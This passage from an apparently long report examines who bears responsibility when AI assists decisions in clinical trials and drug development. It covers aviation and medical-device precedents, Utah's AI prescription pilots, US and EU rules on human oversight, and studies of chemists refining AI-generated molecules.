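One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the automation disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of them had done most of their flying in automated aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. The pilots stalled the plane and failed to recover. The official report listed several causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus knew before the crash that these sensors could ice up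 and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's original safety features would probably have stopped it, but they did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Even so, the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges.

Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent, and the Uber driver may have been watching a video. Blame can also fall on the manufacturer, as it did in inquiries into the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the public heard of the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish chose the cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common moral crumple zones are. They also concern public blame more than court judgments.

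The same problem could arise in clinical trials. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, much as the ICH guideline makes the investigator responsible for decisions that others prepare. In the British interviews reported in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most participants thought clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility. But one doctor, who signs treatment orders, wondered how far developers should share the blame for an AI's bad advice.

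Lotz and Wenzel state that only people who are able to check an AI's output can bear responsibility, and these cases suggest the same. Checking requires the evidence behind the output, enough time and expertise to assess it, and the power to stop the decision. A manager who allows a coordinator five minutes for a record that takes 37 should therefore share responsibility for what the coordinator misses. A doctor who could have checked but didn't bother is still responsible.

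### A participant harmed by a wrong decision

Suppose the invented hospital is testing a drug that can weaken the heart, and the protocol excludes anyone who has had heart failure. One patient had an episode six years ago at another hospital, and the only record of it is a scanned letter. The program cannot read scans, so it reports "no history of heart failure found". The coordinator accepts this and the investigator confirms it. The screening tests look normal because the heart has recovered. After the second dose, the patient develops severe heart failure.

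| Party | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | That the file contained a scanned letter, but perhaps not that the program ignored it | Read the letter, given enough time |
| Investigator | The patient's own account of past illnesses | Asked the patient about heart trouble before confirming |
| Sponsor, the company responsible for the trial | The drug's risk to the heart, and similar mistakes at other hospitals | Required a second source for heart history, or asked how each hospital used its software |
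| Vendor | That the program skips scans, and how much it misses as a result | Shown "1 document not read" beside the result |

There is no responsibility gap here, because each party could have done something. The investigator could have asked the patient, which was the best check independent of the program. The vendor knew the most about the fault and could have remedied it easily. But the coordinator's initials are on the form, so a hurried inquiry might examine only the coordinator's part.

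Small changes in the facts would shift the blame. If the vendor had warned the hospital about scans and the managers had not told staff, much of the blame would move to the managers. If the coordinator had known about the limitation and had been given an hour to review the record, the coordinator would have little excuse.

A vendor might also have misstated how reliable its program was. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes a 2024 case involving Pieces Technologies, which sold AI-generated clinical summaries to at least four American hospital systems. The company settled with the Texas Attorney General after an investigation found that its advertised error rates were likely inaccurate. Doctors and nurses had relied on the summaries, though nobody had independently verified their error rate. A coordinator who checks output lightly because a vendor gave a false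 error rate has made a reasonable decision based on bad information.

The same paper maintains that using AI agents does not move responsibility away from the investigator or sponsor. It calls for a timestamped record of who authorised protocol changes, participant withdrawals and the escalation of safety problems, and on what basis. Eligibility decisions should be added to this list, because the record would then show whether the coordinator had opened the letter or had seen only the program's summary.

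Suppose the program did read the letter, but the letter was so misleading that an experienced cardiologist would also have thought the episode harmless. Nobody is to blame, but the investigator still owes the patient an explanation, just as the lorry driver owes one. The patient also needs treatment and compensation, whether or not anyone is at fault. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

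### Could the organisation answer instead?

If insurance can pay when nobody is to blame, an organisation could perhaps answer for every decision its software makes, without a person answering for each one. Utah is trying this in routine care. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced a programme in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The programme covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

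Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each category of medication. Doctronic's system then decides by itself, except that it refers uncertain cases to a doctor, and the company has a random 10% of later cases checked. A co-founder told IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk," and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

This arrangement has advantages. Employees don't have to pretend to have checked decisions they never saw, so they don't take the blame for failures they couldn't control. An injured patient can claim compensation from an insured company. If the company corrects a fault in the software, every later patient benefits, which helps more people than disciplining one coordinator would.

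Hospitals already treat laboratory analysers this way. Lotz and Wenzel explain that a laboratory validates an analyser against reference standards and does not recheck it with every use. They add that this suits fixed tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to validate an agent that gets a different task each time. Prescreening for a single trial is a fairly fixed task, so it suits this approach better than the work of a drug discovery agent does.

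A doctor who signs a prescription normally bears legal responsibility for it, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Audits also protect individual patients less than they seem to. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. If every mismatch were an error by the system, 1,000 renewals would contain eight errors, and a random 10% sample would miss all eight about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Over many thousands of renewals, the audit would estimate the error rate well but miss most of the affected patients.

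For clinical trials, the bigger problem is that liability works only if somebody makes a claim. The participant with heart failure will probably make one, but wrongly excluded patients will not, because they rarely know about the mistake. A hospital could exclude a quarter of its suitable patients without ever paying compensation, so it has little financial reason to check the excluded records unless a sponsor or regulator insists.

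Hayes-Mota proposes that a named person review and sign off each AI-assisted decision on a drug's critical path, with the board ultimately accountable. This is practical for choosing a target, because a company makes that decision only a few times a year and can give someone weeks to examine the evidence. But a person can't practically review each of 40,000 compounds that a model has ranked, or every patient record in a large hospital. In those cases, a named person could answer for the system instead, because one person has time to check how its makers tested it, which errors it tends to make, what the audits find and whether it should keep running.

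## Where do laws and regulators draw the line?

A company that wants to make a named person responsible for its AI needs to know whether that person can take responsibility for the system as a whole or must approve each decision. No single law settles this, and legislators and regulators have chosen different tests. Only some of their rules are binding.

| Rule | What the line depends on | Legal force in late 2026 |
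|---|---|---|
| US device law, with FDA guidance on decision support | Whether a health professional can review the basis of a recommendation | The law binds; the guidance, final since January 2026, does not |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Whether a solely automated decision significantly affects a person | Binding since 2018 |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Whether the system belongs to a high-risk class | In force, but the duty to oversee starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
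| Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing guidelines | The type of model, and how critical its task is | Draft |
| Ten principles from the EMA and the FDA | The risk of the particular use | Not binding; published in January 2026 |
| ICH E6(R3), the guideline for clinical trials | Who is the investigator and who is the sponsor | A guideline that other, binding laws support |

### Can a professional check the reasoning?

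In the United States, software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category. The FDA, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how it applies the law's four criteria. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from a measuring device such as a heart monitor.
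2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, if doctors can check the reasoning behind a recommendation, the law leaves it to them to protect patients from a bad one. Otherwise, the FDA oversees the software. The software is still legal, but its maker has to meet the requirements for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale.

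The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show which of the individual patient's data are missing or unexpected. A prescreening program designed this way would have shown the coordinator in the heart failure example that it had not read the scanned letter.

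The FDA does not think a doctor can properly review software's recommendation in an emergency, because there is too little time and automation bias gets worse. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it will oversee the same software as a device if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

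The January 2026 revision mainly changed how the FDA treats software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 version, such software failed the third criterion because it did not offer the doctor a choice. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example it gives is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. National Law Review reports that the agency also dropped urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, though it remains a reason to fail the fourth. The FDA issued the revision on 6 January and replaced it with the current text on 29 January.

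According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", and it has chosen not to enforce the law here rather than reinterpret it. Software that gives a single answer is therefore still legally a device, and a later commissioner could start enforcing the rules without asking Congress. The agency also skipped public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

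The new policy may weaken the doctor's check, because a doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of three can agree to it without thinking about how the options differ. That does little harm if the other two are unsuitable, but the software's maker will usually be the first to judge whether they are.

The test also fits clinical research poorly. A program that graded biopsies for patient care, as AIM-NASH does for trials, would fail the first criterion however carefully a pathologist checked its grades. The test may not cover prescreening, because finding candidates for a trial is arguably neither diagnosis nor treatment. The law requires that a professional be able to check a recommendation, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. If the FDA did apply the test to prescreening, the ranking version of the invented hospital's software could therefore pass by showing its reasons for all 300 patients,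 even though the coordinator reads only ten records.

### How does the decision affect the person?

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

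Article 22 can still apply when a person is involved in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approves the system's output without assessing it would not meet this standard.

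In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

By the same reasoning, the score that puts a patient 200th on the coordinator's list could be the decision, since the coordinator stops after ten. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), guidance from the British data protection regulator, divides AI decisions into fully automated ones and ones with a human in the loop. That division doesn't clearly cover a list of 300 patients on which a person decides only the first ten cases. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten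 the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and the strictest limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

It is less clear whether missing an invitation to a trial affects a patient significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The EU authorities give access to health services as an example of a significant effect, and for someone with pancreatic cancer a trial may be the best option left. If Article 22 applies, a European hospital that used the removal version would need either a suitable law or each patient's explicit consent before the software excluded them. Prescreening usually happens before anyone has asked the patients anything, so the simplest solution would be for someone with enough time to review the exclusions.

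Article 22 covers only decisions about an identifiable person. It gives future patients no protection when a program picks the wrong protein for a company to work on.

### Is the system in the high-risk class?

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the maker must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

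Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A human-on-the-loop arrangement can therefore satisfy the Act, as long as the person can actually intervene.

Most AI in drug development falls outside the high-risk class. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product regulated by certain EU laws, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Those laws cover medical devices but not medicines. A program that diagnoses cancer from a scan may therefore be high-risk, while one that picks a drug target or analyses trial results usually is not. Prescreening is again hard to classify. Annex III lists emergency triage and systems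 that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for public healthcare, but screening people for a trial fits neither description well. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, address such questions.

Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts systems "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development. EFPIA, the federation of European drug companies, reads this exemption broadly. In a paper that Pinsent Masons quotes, it argued that AI "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" is exempt.

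The research exemption also depends on what the AI was developed for. A company may use a general chatbot only for research, but nobody developed it specifically for that purpose. This seldom matters for Article 14, because summarising papers is not a high-risk use. It could matter for hospital software that selects trial participants from scans and also diagnoses ordinary patients, because research is not its only purpose and it could be high-risk as a medical device. A separate exemption covers testing AI before it goes on the market, except in real-world conditions.

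For now, nobody has to comply with Article 14. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for products such as medical devices, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The software company IntuitionLabs gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most other parts of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) show that European medicines regulators meeting in June were still waiting for the Commission's staff to explain what the Digital Omnibus would mean for medicines.

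### What type of model is it?

Draft Annex 22 is the only one of these rules that excludes a whole type of AI. European regulators published it in July 2025 as an addition to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards factories follow to keep every batch of a medicine safe and of the same quality. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft accepts only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. PIC/S, the international body of inspectors that helped write it, states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other applications, a qualified person must make sure the output is suitable, an arrangement the draft calls human-in-the-loop.

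If a manufacturer tests a permitted model less because a person makes the decision, it must keep records of that person's reviews, and for critical processes the person may have to check every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case that shows the danger of relying on review instead of testing. A drug company used an AI tool to rate how serious its manufacturing faults were. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the team later compared several months of ratings, it found that the tool had never rated a fault at one site above medium, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a sterile production site, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked words the tool relied on, such as "sterile".

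More testing would probably have revealed the problem earlier. Under the draft, manufacturers should divide their data into subgroups, for instance by site, and include every subgroup in the tests. But a manufacturer that relied on its quality team to catch errors might skip this subgroup testing. Checking outputs one at a time is a poor substitute for testing, because some errors only become visible across many cases.

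Companies and researchers had other objections. The draft drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026), and *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) lists the ban on particular technologies among the main complaints. ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, argues that risk is a spectrum and that the draft's two categories, critical and non-critical, are too crude. It also says the draft never defines a "direct" impact on patients, so cautious companies may treat almost everything as critical. It wants automated monitoring to flag unusual results so that people don't have to check every output. LifeFactFuture, a Finnish consortium, warns in *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22* that the ban would put European companies at a disadvantage against American ones.

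ISPE's alternative to checking everything is attractive, but it might not have helped Bhandari's client, because a monitoring program flags results that look unusual and each of those ratings looked ordinary.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that varying output is a weak reason for a ban. People also give different answers on different days, and factories manage this by training them, monitoring their work and making a named person accountable. But Drapeau also finds that four of the draft's controls are hard to apply to language models. A manufacturer cannot prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. The model's explanation may not match how it reached the answer, and its confidence may be only weakly related to whether the answer is true. The vendor may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

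These are better reasons for caution than variable output, and regulators could base the rule on them. They could ask whether the manufacturer can show how well a system performs a particular task, and whether it would notice if the system changed. That rule might allow a language model that a manufacturer runs on its own computers and has tested thoroughly for one task. It would also exclude some models that the draft allows, because a model with consistent output can still be consistently wrong.

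Regulators are considering a change of this kind. In Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters would decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact on quality and patients instead of its type.

To inform that decision, the EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. In *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* (2026), the agency asked how much human-in-the-loop oversight generative AI still needs once guardrails (technical and organisational safeguards) are in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.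 Speakers from industry and professional associations lead all six topics in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), so the case for allowing generative AI was probably well represented.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November. The EMA had hoped to finish it in 2026, but the June minutes give early 2027 for publication. Even the final version will be guidance, because the binding duties come from the EU legislation behind it (IntuitionLabs, 2026).

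In the United States, an older, binding rule requires human review in drug factories. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The agency cited a general regulation on quality units and needed no special rule for AI.

### How risky is the use?

The EMA and the FDA took a more flexible approach in their joint *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The ten principles apply to AI that produces or analyses evidence about a drug, from laboratory and animal studies to safety monitoring after approval. Most describe uncontroversial good practice, such as documenting data and involving the right experts.

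Two of the ten principles affect how decisions are divided between people and AI. Principle 2 makes validation and oversight proportionate to the context of use and the model risk, terms the FDA also uses in its draft guidance on model credibility. Principle 8 calls for assessing the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. None of the ten requires a person to approve an output. Principle 1 calls for AI to be "human-centric by design", but that phrase is too vague to determine who should make a decision.

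Testing the complete system makes sense because, in Parikh's trial, the program made staff better at reading biomarkers but worse at judging performance status. Tests of the program alone would have missed both effects. But a company could find that its reviewer adds nothing and remove the reviewer while still following the principles. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the reviewer was there only to improve accuracy or also to be accountable to patients, which the principles do not address.

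The principles leave much to companies' judgment. When industry associations asked the EMA for templates and examples in February, regulators warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context. They added that ultimate responsibility lies with trial sponsors and the companies that apply for approval. Some more specific guidance is coming. The June minutes mention a workshop on AI in clinical development for early 2027 and a consultation on AI in pharmacovigilance for the second quarter. In early responses to a survey about the pharmacovigilance guidance, regulators and companies rated human oversight as the most critical topic.

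### Who is responsible in a trial?

The ICH guideline on good clinical practice, whose current version, E6(R3), dates from January 2025, is more specific about who is responsible for what. It makes the investigator responsible for participants at one site and the sponsor responsible for the whole trial, including the reliability of its data. Both keep their responsibility when they delegate work, for instance when a sponsor hires a contract research company, and both must supervise that work in proportion to the risk.

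E6(R3) has no separate rules for AI, so a prescreening program counts as a computerised system. Whoever puts the system in place for the trial must make sure it is fit for purpose. If the sponsor supplied the program that missed the scanned letter about heart failure, the sponsor should have found out that it skips scans. If the hospital bought the program for the trial, the hospital and the investigator had that duty. In both cases, the investigator is responsible for the decision to enrol the patient. The vendor is accountable mainly to its customer, through a contract.

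The guideline is not law, but the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors and investigators to take appropriate account of it. American regulations separately make investigators responsible for protecting the people in their trials.

But these duties mainly protect participants. The 260 patients whom the removal version deletes never become participants, so the guideline gives them little beyond a general warning against excluding groups of people unnecessarily. Article 22 of the GDPR may offer them more, but only in Europe and only if they find out they were deleted.

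### An automated prescriber in Utah

None of these rules bans automated decision-makers in general. Utah already lets Doctronic's system renew prescriptions, and in October 2026 Becker's Hospital Review reported that Nolla Health had begun a state-approved pilot there in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company describes the pilot as the first of its kind in the country. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

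Supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription (a human-in-the-loop arrangement). From then until the 500th patient, the AI's prescription takes effect and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample each week, so most prescriptions go unreviewed.

The early stages give only a rough idea of how often the AI is wrong. If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, because a system that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 cases without a mistake, it could still be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake. This much certainty seems enough for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using if it irritates the skin, but it would not be enough for enrolling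 people in a trial of a drug that can weaken the heart.

Utah's permission also covers only state rules, because a state cannot waive federal device law. Once patients receive prescriptions that no professional has seen, the system does not meet the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support.

According to Becker's, the stages depend on the number of patients. It would be safer if they also depended on results. The AI would then move to the next stage only if its error rate was low enough, and would go back to full approval if the weekly sample showed more mistakes or the company changed the model.

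## How do researchers keep control by refining AI output?

Most laws and guidelines on oversight concern a person who approves an output, rejects it or stops the system. People who design molecules often work more gradually, through a process called interactive refinement. They correct or restrict what a program produces, the program makes a new version, and they correct that too. The chemists who designed rentosertib worked this way, giving feedback between rounds and sometimes improving molecules by hand.

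Researchers can correct a system's goal, the predictions it uses, a single molecule, or the choice of the next experiment, and they can fill gaps in a patient's record. A change to the goal affects every later suggestion, while an addition to one patient's record affects only that patient.

### Correcting the goal

A molecule-designing program generates molecules that score highly on a formula, called the scoring function, so a badly written formula produces many useless molecules. Normally a chemist writes the formula, looks at the molecules, changes some numbers and runs the program again. In *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) tried to replace some of this trial and error with a program that infers part of the formula from the chemist's reactions to molecules.

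The chemist first lists the properties that matter, gives each one a weight, and guesses a range of good values. Every molecule then gets a mark between 0 and 1 for each property, close to 1 inside the range and lower outside it. The score combines the marks:

S = φ₁^w₁ × φ₂^w₂ × φ₃^w₃ × …

Here φ is the mark for a property, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies the marks, a molecule that does very badly on one property scores poorly even if its other marks are excellent. The weights stay as the chemist set them, while the program learns the lower and upper limits of each range.

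It does this in two loops. In the outer loop, a generator called REINVENT, which writes molecules as strings of characters, produces about 1,000 to 10,000 candidates that score well under the current formula. In the inner loop, the program shows the chemist some of them, the chemist marks each one as good or not good, and the program adjusts the ranges to fit the answers. REINVENT then starts again with the adjusted formula.

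Sundin and colleagues estimate that a chemist can give about 200 answers at most, so the program should choose carefully which molecules to show. It might never discover that a range was wrong if it showed only the highest-scoring molecules, but showing only the most uncertain ones would take up much of the chemist's time with poor molecules. Thompson sampling is one compromise. The program assigns a probability to each of many possible ranges and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it still tries unlikely ranges occasionally. It then shows the molecule that would score best if the drawn range were correct.

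### One rejection and three molecules

Suppose that two properties of a molecule count equally: its size and how readily it dissolves in fat, which chemists measure on a scale called logP. (The numbers here are invented, and the method is simplified.) The program already has the right range for size. For logP, it assigns a 50% probability to each of two upper limits, 3 and 5. A molecule scores 0.9 for logP if its value is below the limit and 0.1 if it is above.

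| Molecule | logP | Mark for size | Score if the limit is 5 | Score if the limit is 3 | Average score before the answer | Average score after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The program draws the limit of 5, so it shows the chemist molecule A, and the chemist rejects it. Sundin and colleagues treat a molecule's score as the probability that the chemist will call it good. The chemist would therefore reject A with probability 0.1 if the limit is 5 and 0.7 if the limit is 3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the limit is 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875.

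The weights have not changed, but C has moved from last place to first. B has dropped to last, although the chemist never saw it. In the full method, the program estimates both limits of every range at once and gives REINVENT the averages. In this example, the average upper limit would fall from 4 to 3.25, and the next batch would contain fewer molecules like A and B.

Refinement is efficient because one answer can re-rank thousands of molecules. But the program may infer the wrong reason for the answer. Perhaps the chemist rejected molecule A because part of it would break down in water. The program can only attribute the rejection to logP or size, neither of which measures stability, so it ranks molecule B lower for a fault that B may not have.

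### A simulated chemist, and then a real one

In the main tests, Sundin and colleagues replaced the chemist with a program that rated each molecule as good with a probability equal to its score on a drug-likeness formula hidden from the system. The system started with poor estimates of the ranges of seven properties and received 110 ratings in each of two rounds, slightly more than the intended budget. After one round, its molecules scored significantly better on the hidden formula than those from the untuned generator. The method of choosing which molecules to rate made no significant difference, and random choice did about as well as Thompson sampling.

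Thompson sampling helped more in a harder task, where the system had no list of properties. It had to learn from the answers alone which molecules act on the dopamine D2 receptor (DRD2), a target of many antipsychotic drugs. When the answers were accurate, the system needed fewer than 70 answers on average to raise the molecules' average score to 0.6 out of 1, and fewer than 170 to raise it close to 0.8. When the researchers added a lot of random error to the answers, it needed up to 190 to reach 0.6.

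A medicinal chemist among the co-authors then did three short runs, giving 100 answers in each. On average, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.52. In the best run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, but another run did not improve, which Sundin and colleagues attributed to the poor random sample of molecules it started from. The chemist also found the best run easier to judge because it showed more active molecules. These runs show that the method can work with a person, but three runs with one chemist are too few to show how often it will.

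The scores in the DRD2 task came from a prediction model that the researchers trained on a large database of known compounds. Nobody made the new molecules, so some of the highest-scoring ones could fail in a lab test.

### Correcting the predictor

A good scoring function still fails if the program mispredicts which molecules satisfy it. Programs that predict a molecule's activity learn from tested compounds and are less reliable with unfamiliar ones. A generator makes this worse because it searches for molecules with high predicted activity, so it tends to find those whose activity the predictor overestimates.

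In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) have experts check such predictions. REINVENT pauses after a set number of steps, and the program selects a small batch of molecules with high predicted activity. The expert uses a slider from 0% to 100% to show how much they agree with each prediction. A molecule rated 40% enters the training data as "inactive" with a weight of 0.6, so a firm answer changes the predictor more than a hesitant one. The program then retrains the predictor, and REINVENT continues with the new version.

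To select the molecules, Nahal and colleagues mainly use a rule called expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It favours a molecule if an answer about it would reduce the uncertainty about the most promising candidates:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of KL[ p(y, y* | x, x*) ‖ p(y | x) · p(y* | x*) ]

In this formula, x is the molecule the expert might see and y is whether it is active. The average is over the 1,000 generated molecules with the highest predictions, each called x*, and y* is whether x* is active. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distribution to the left of the double bar is for y and y* together, and the one to the right is what it would be if y and y* were unrelated. If an answer about x would give no information about x*, the two distributions are the same and the value is zero.

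This differs from picking the molecule with the most uncertain prediction, as a small example shows. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Suppose it has only four trees. Trees 1 and 2 predict that a promising molecule P is active, and trees 3 and 4 predict that it is inactive. The trees split the same way on molecule M, but on molecule N, trees 1 and 3 predict active and trees 2 and 4 predict inactive.

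The forest is equally uncertain about M and N because its four trees split two to two on each. An answer about M would leave two trees that agree about P, so it would give one bit of information about P, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. The two trees left after an answer about N would disagree about P, so that answer would give no information about it. EPIG would therefore select M for the expert to review.

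Feedback from simulated experts made the predictor more accurate whichever rule chose the molecules. In a test on a property related to logP, with very noisy answers, the average error was 2.15 without feedback, 1.91 with random selection and 1.35 with EPIG. EPIG had no such advantage in the DRD2 tests. In one of them, the average error fell from 0.61 to 0.23 with EPIG and to 0.15 with random selection, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Nahal and colleagues still chose EPIG for their experiments with people, partly because the molecules it led to in that test looked more drug-like.

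### Three chemists and two questions

Three chemists, all co-authors, then judged 150 molecules each. The aim was to design molecules that act on DRD2, look like drugs and do not disturb the heart's rhythm. The table gives averages for the 500 highest-scoring molecules at the end. The reference model is a separate predictor whose predictions Nahal and colleagues treated as correct.

| | No feedback | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
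|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted DRD2 activity | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DRD2 activity by the reference model | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Average error of the predictions | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Feedback from each of the three chemists reduced the prediction error, but only chemist 3's clearly produced more active molecules. With the other two, the error fell mainly because the predictions became less optimistic, which helps a team decide how many molecules to make but does not give it better ones.

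Chemists 1 and 2 misunderstood the on-screen question, "How much would you prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder?" Chemist 1 had never worked on DRD2 and took this to mean how attractive the molecule was as a starting point for a drug, so they favoured molecules that were stable and easy to make. Chemist 2 also favoured ones that were easy to make. The program recorded these preferences as judgements about DRD2 activity. The new molecules did become easier to make, although nobody had intended to train the predictor to favour this.

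The researchers reworded the question for chemist 3 to ask how far the chemist agreed with the prediction that the molecule would bind to DRD2. Nahal and colleagues attribute much of the better result to the clearer wording. They may be right, but chemist 3 also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, and one person per condition is too few to separate the two explanations.

### Correcting the molecule

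Sometimes a chemist objects to a specific part of a molecule, such as a toxic ring, but cannot express this with a slider or a "not good" button. In *MolecularCanvas*, Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed six experts (four doctoral students, a computational chemist from industry and the head of a drug discovery programme) about such problems. The experts found it hard to describe a place on a molecule in words, had to switch constantly between programs, and rarely saw evidence for the AI's suggestions. One said that colleagues want "extremely strong proof" before they make a molecule that an AI proposed.

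In MolecularCanvas, a program that Dong and colleagues built, chemists can select atoms on a drawing of the molecule and mark them as a part to keep or avoid, or attach a note about the change they want. They can also set target ranges for properties and borrow features from other molecules.

The language model in Dong and colleagues' system then writes a list of edits, such as replacing the chlorine at one position with fluorine. Standard chemistry software carries out the edits and discards impossible molecules and near-duplicates. Before the software applies the edits, they can be checked against the chemist's marks, which is easier than checking a whole new molecule written by the model.

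The chemist sees the resulting candidates ranked by score, with the requirements each one meets in green and those it misses in red. Each candidate also comes with evidence from two public databases, such as whether a similar drug has a safety warning or has left the market. This gives the chemist something to check, but the evidence is indirect. A warning about a similar drug may not apply to the new molecule, and a lack of reported problems may just mean that nobody has studied anything like it.

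Twelve people tested the program, seven from industry and five graduate students. Each had up to 20 minutes to improve an old antibiotic with MolecularCanvas, and as long again to improve a different one with whatever tools they preferred, such as ChatGPT and separate property calculators. Dong and colleagues measured four things:

- The participants rated both ways of working on 13 questions, including how well they could express their preferences and judge the evidence. MolecularCanvas did better on all 13.
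- On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, MolecularCanvas scored 72.5 and the participants' usual tools 60.8.
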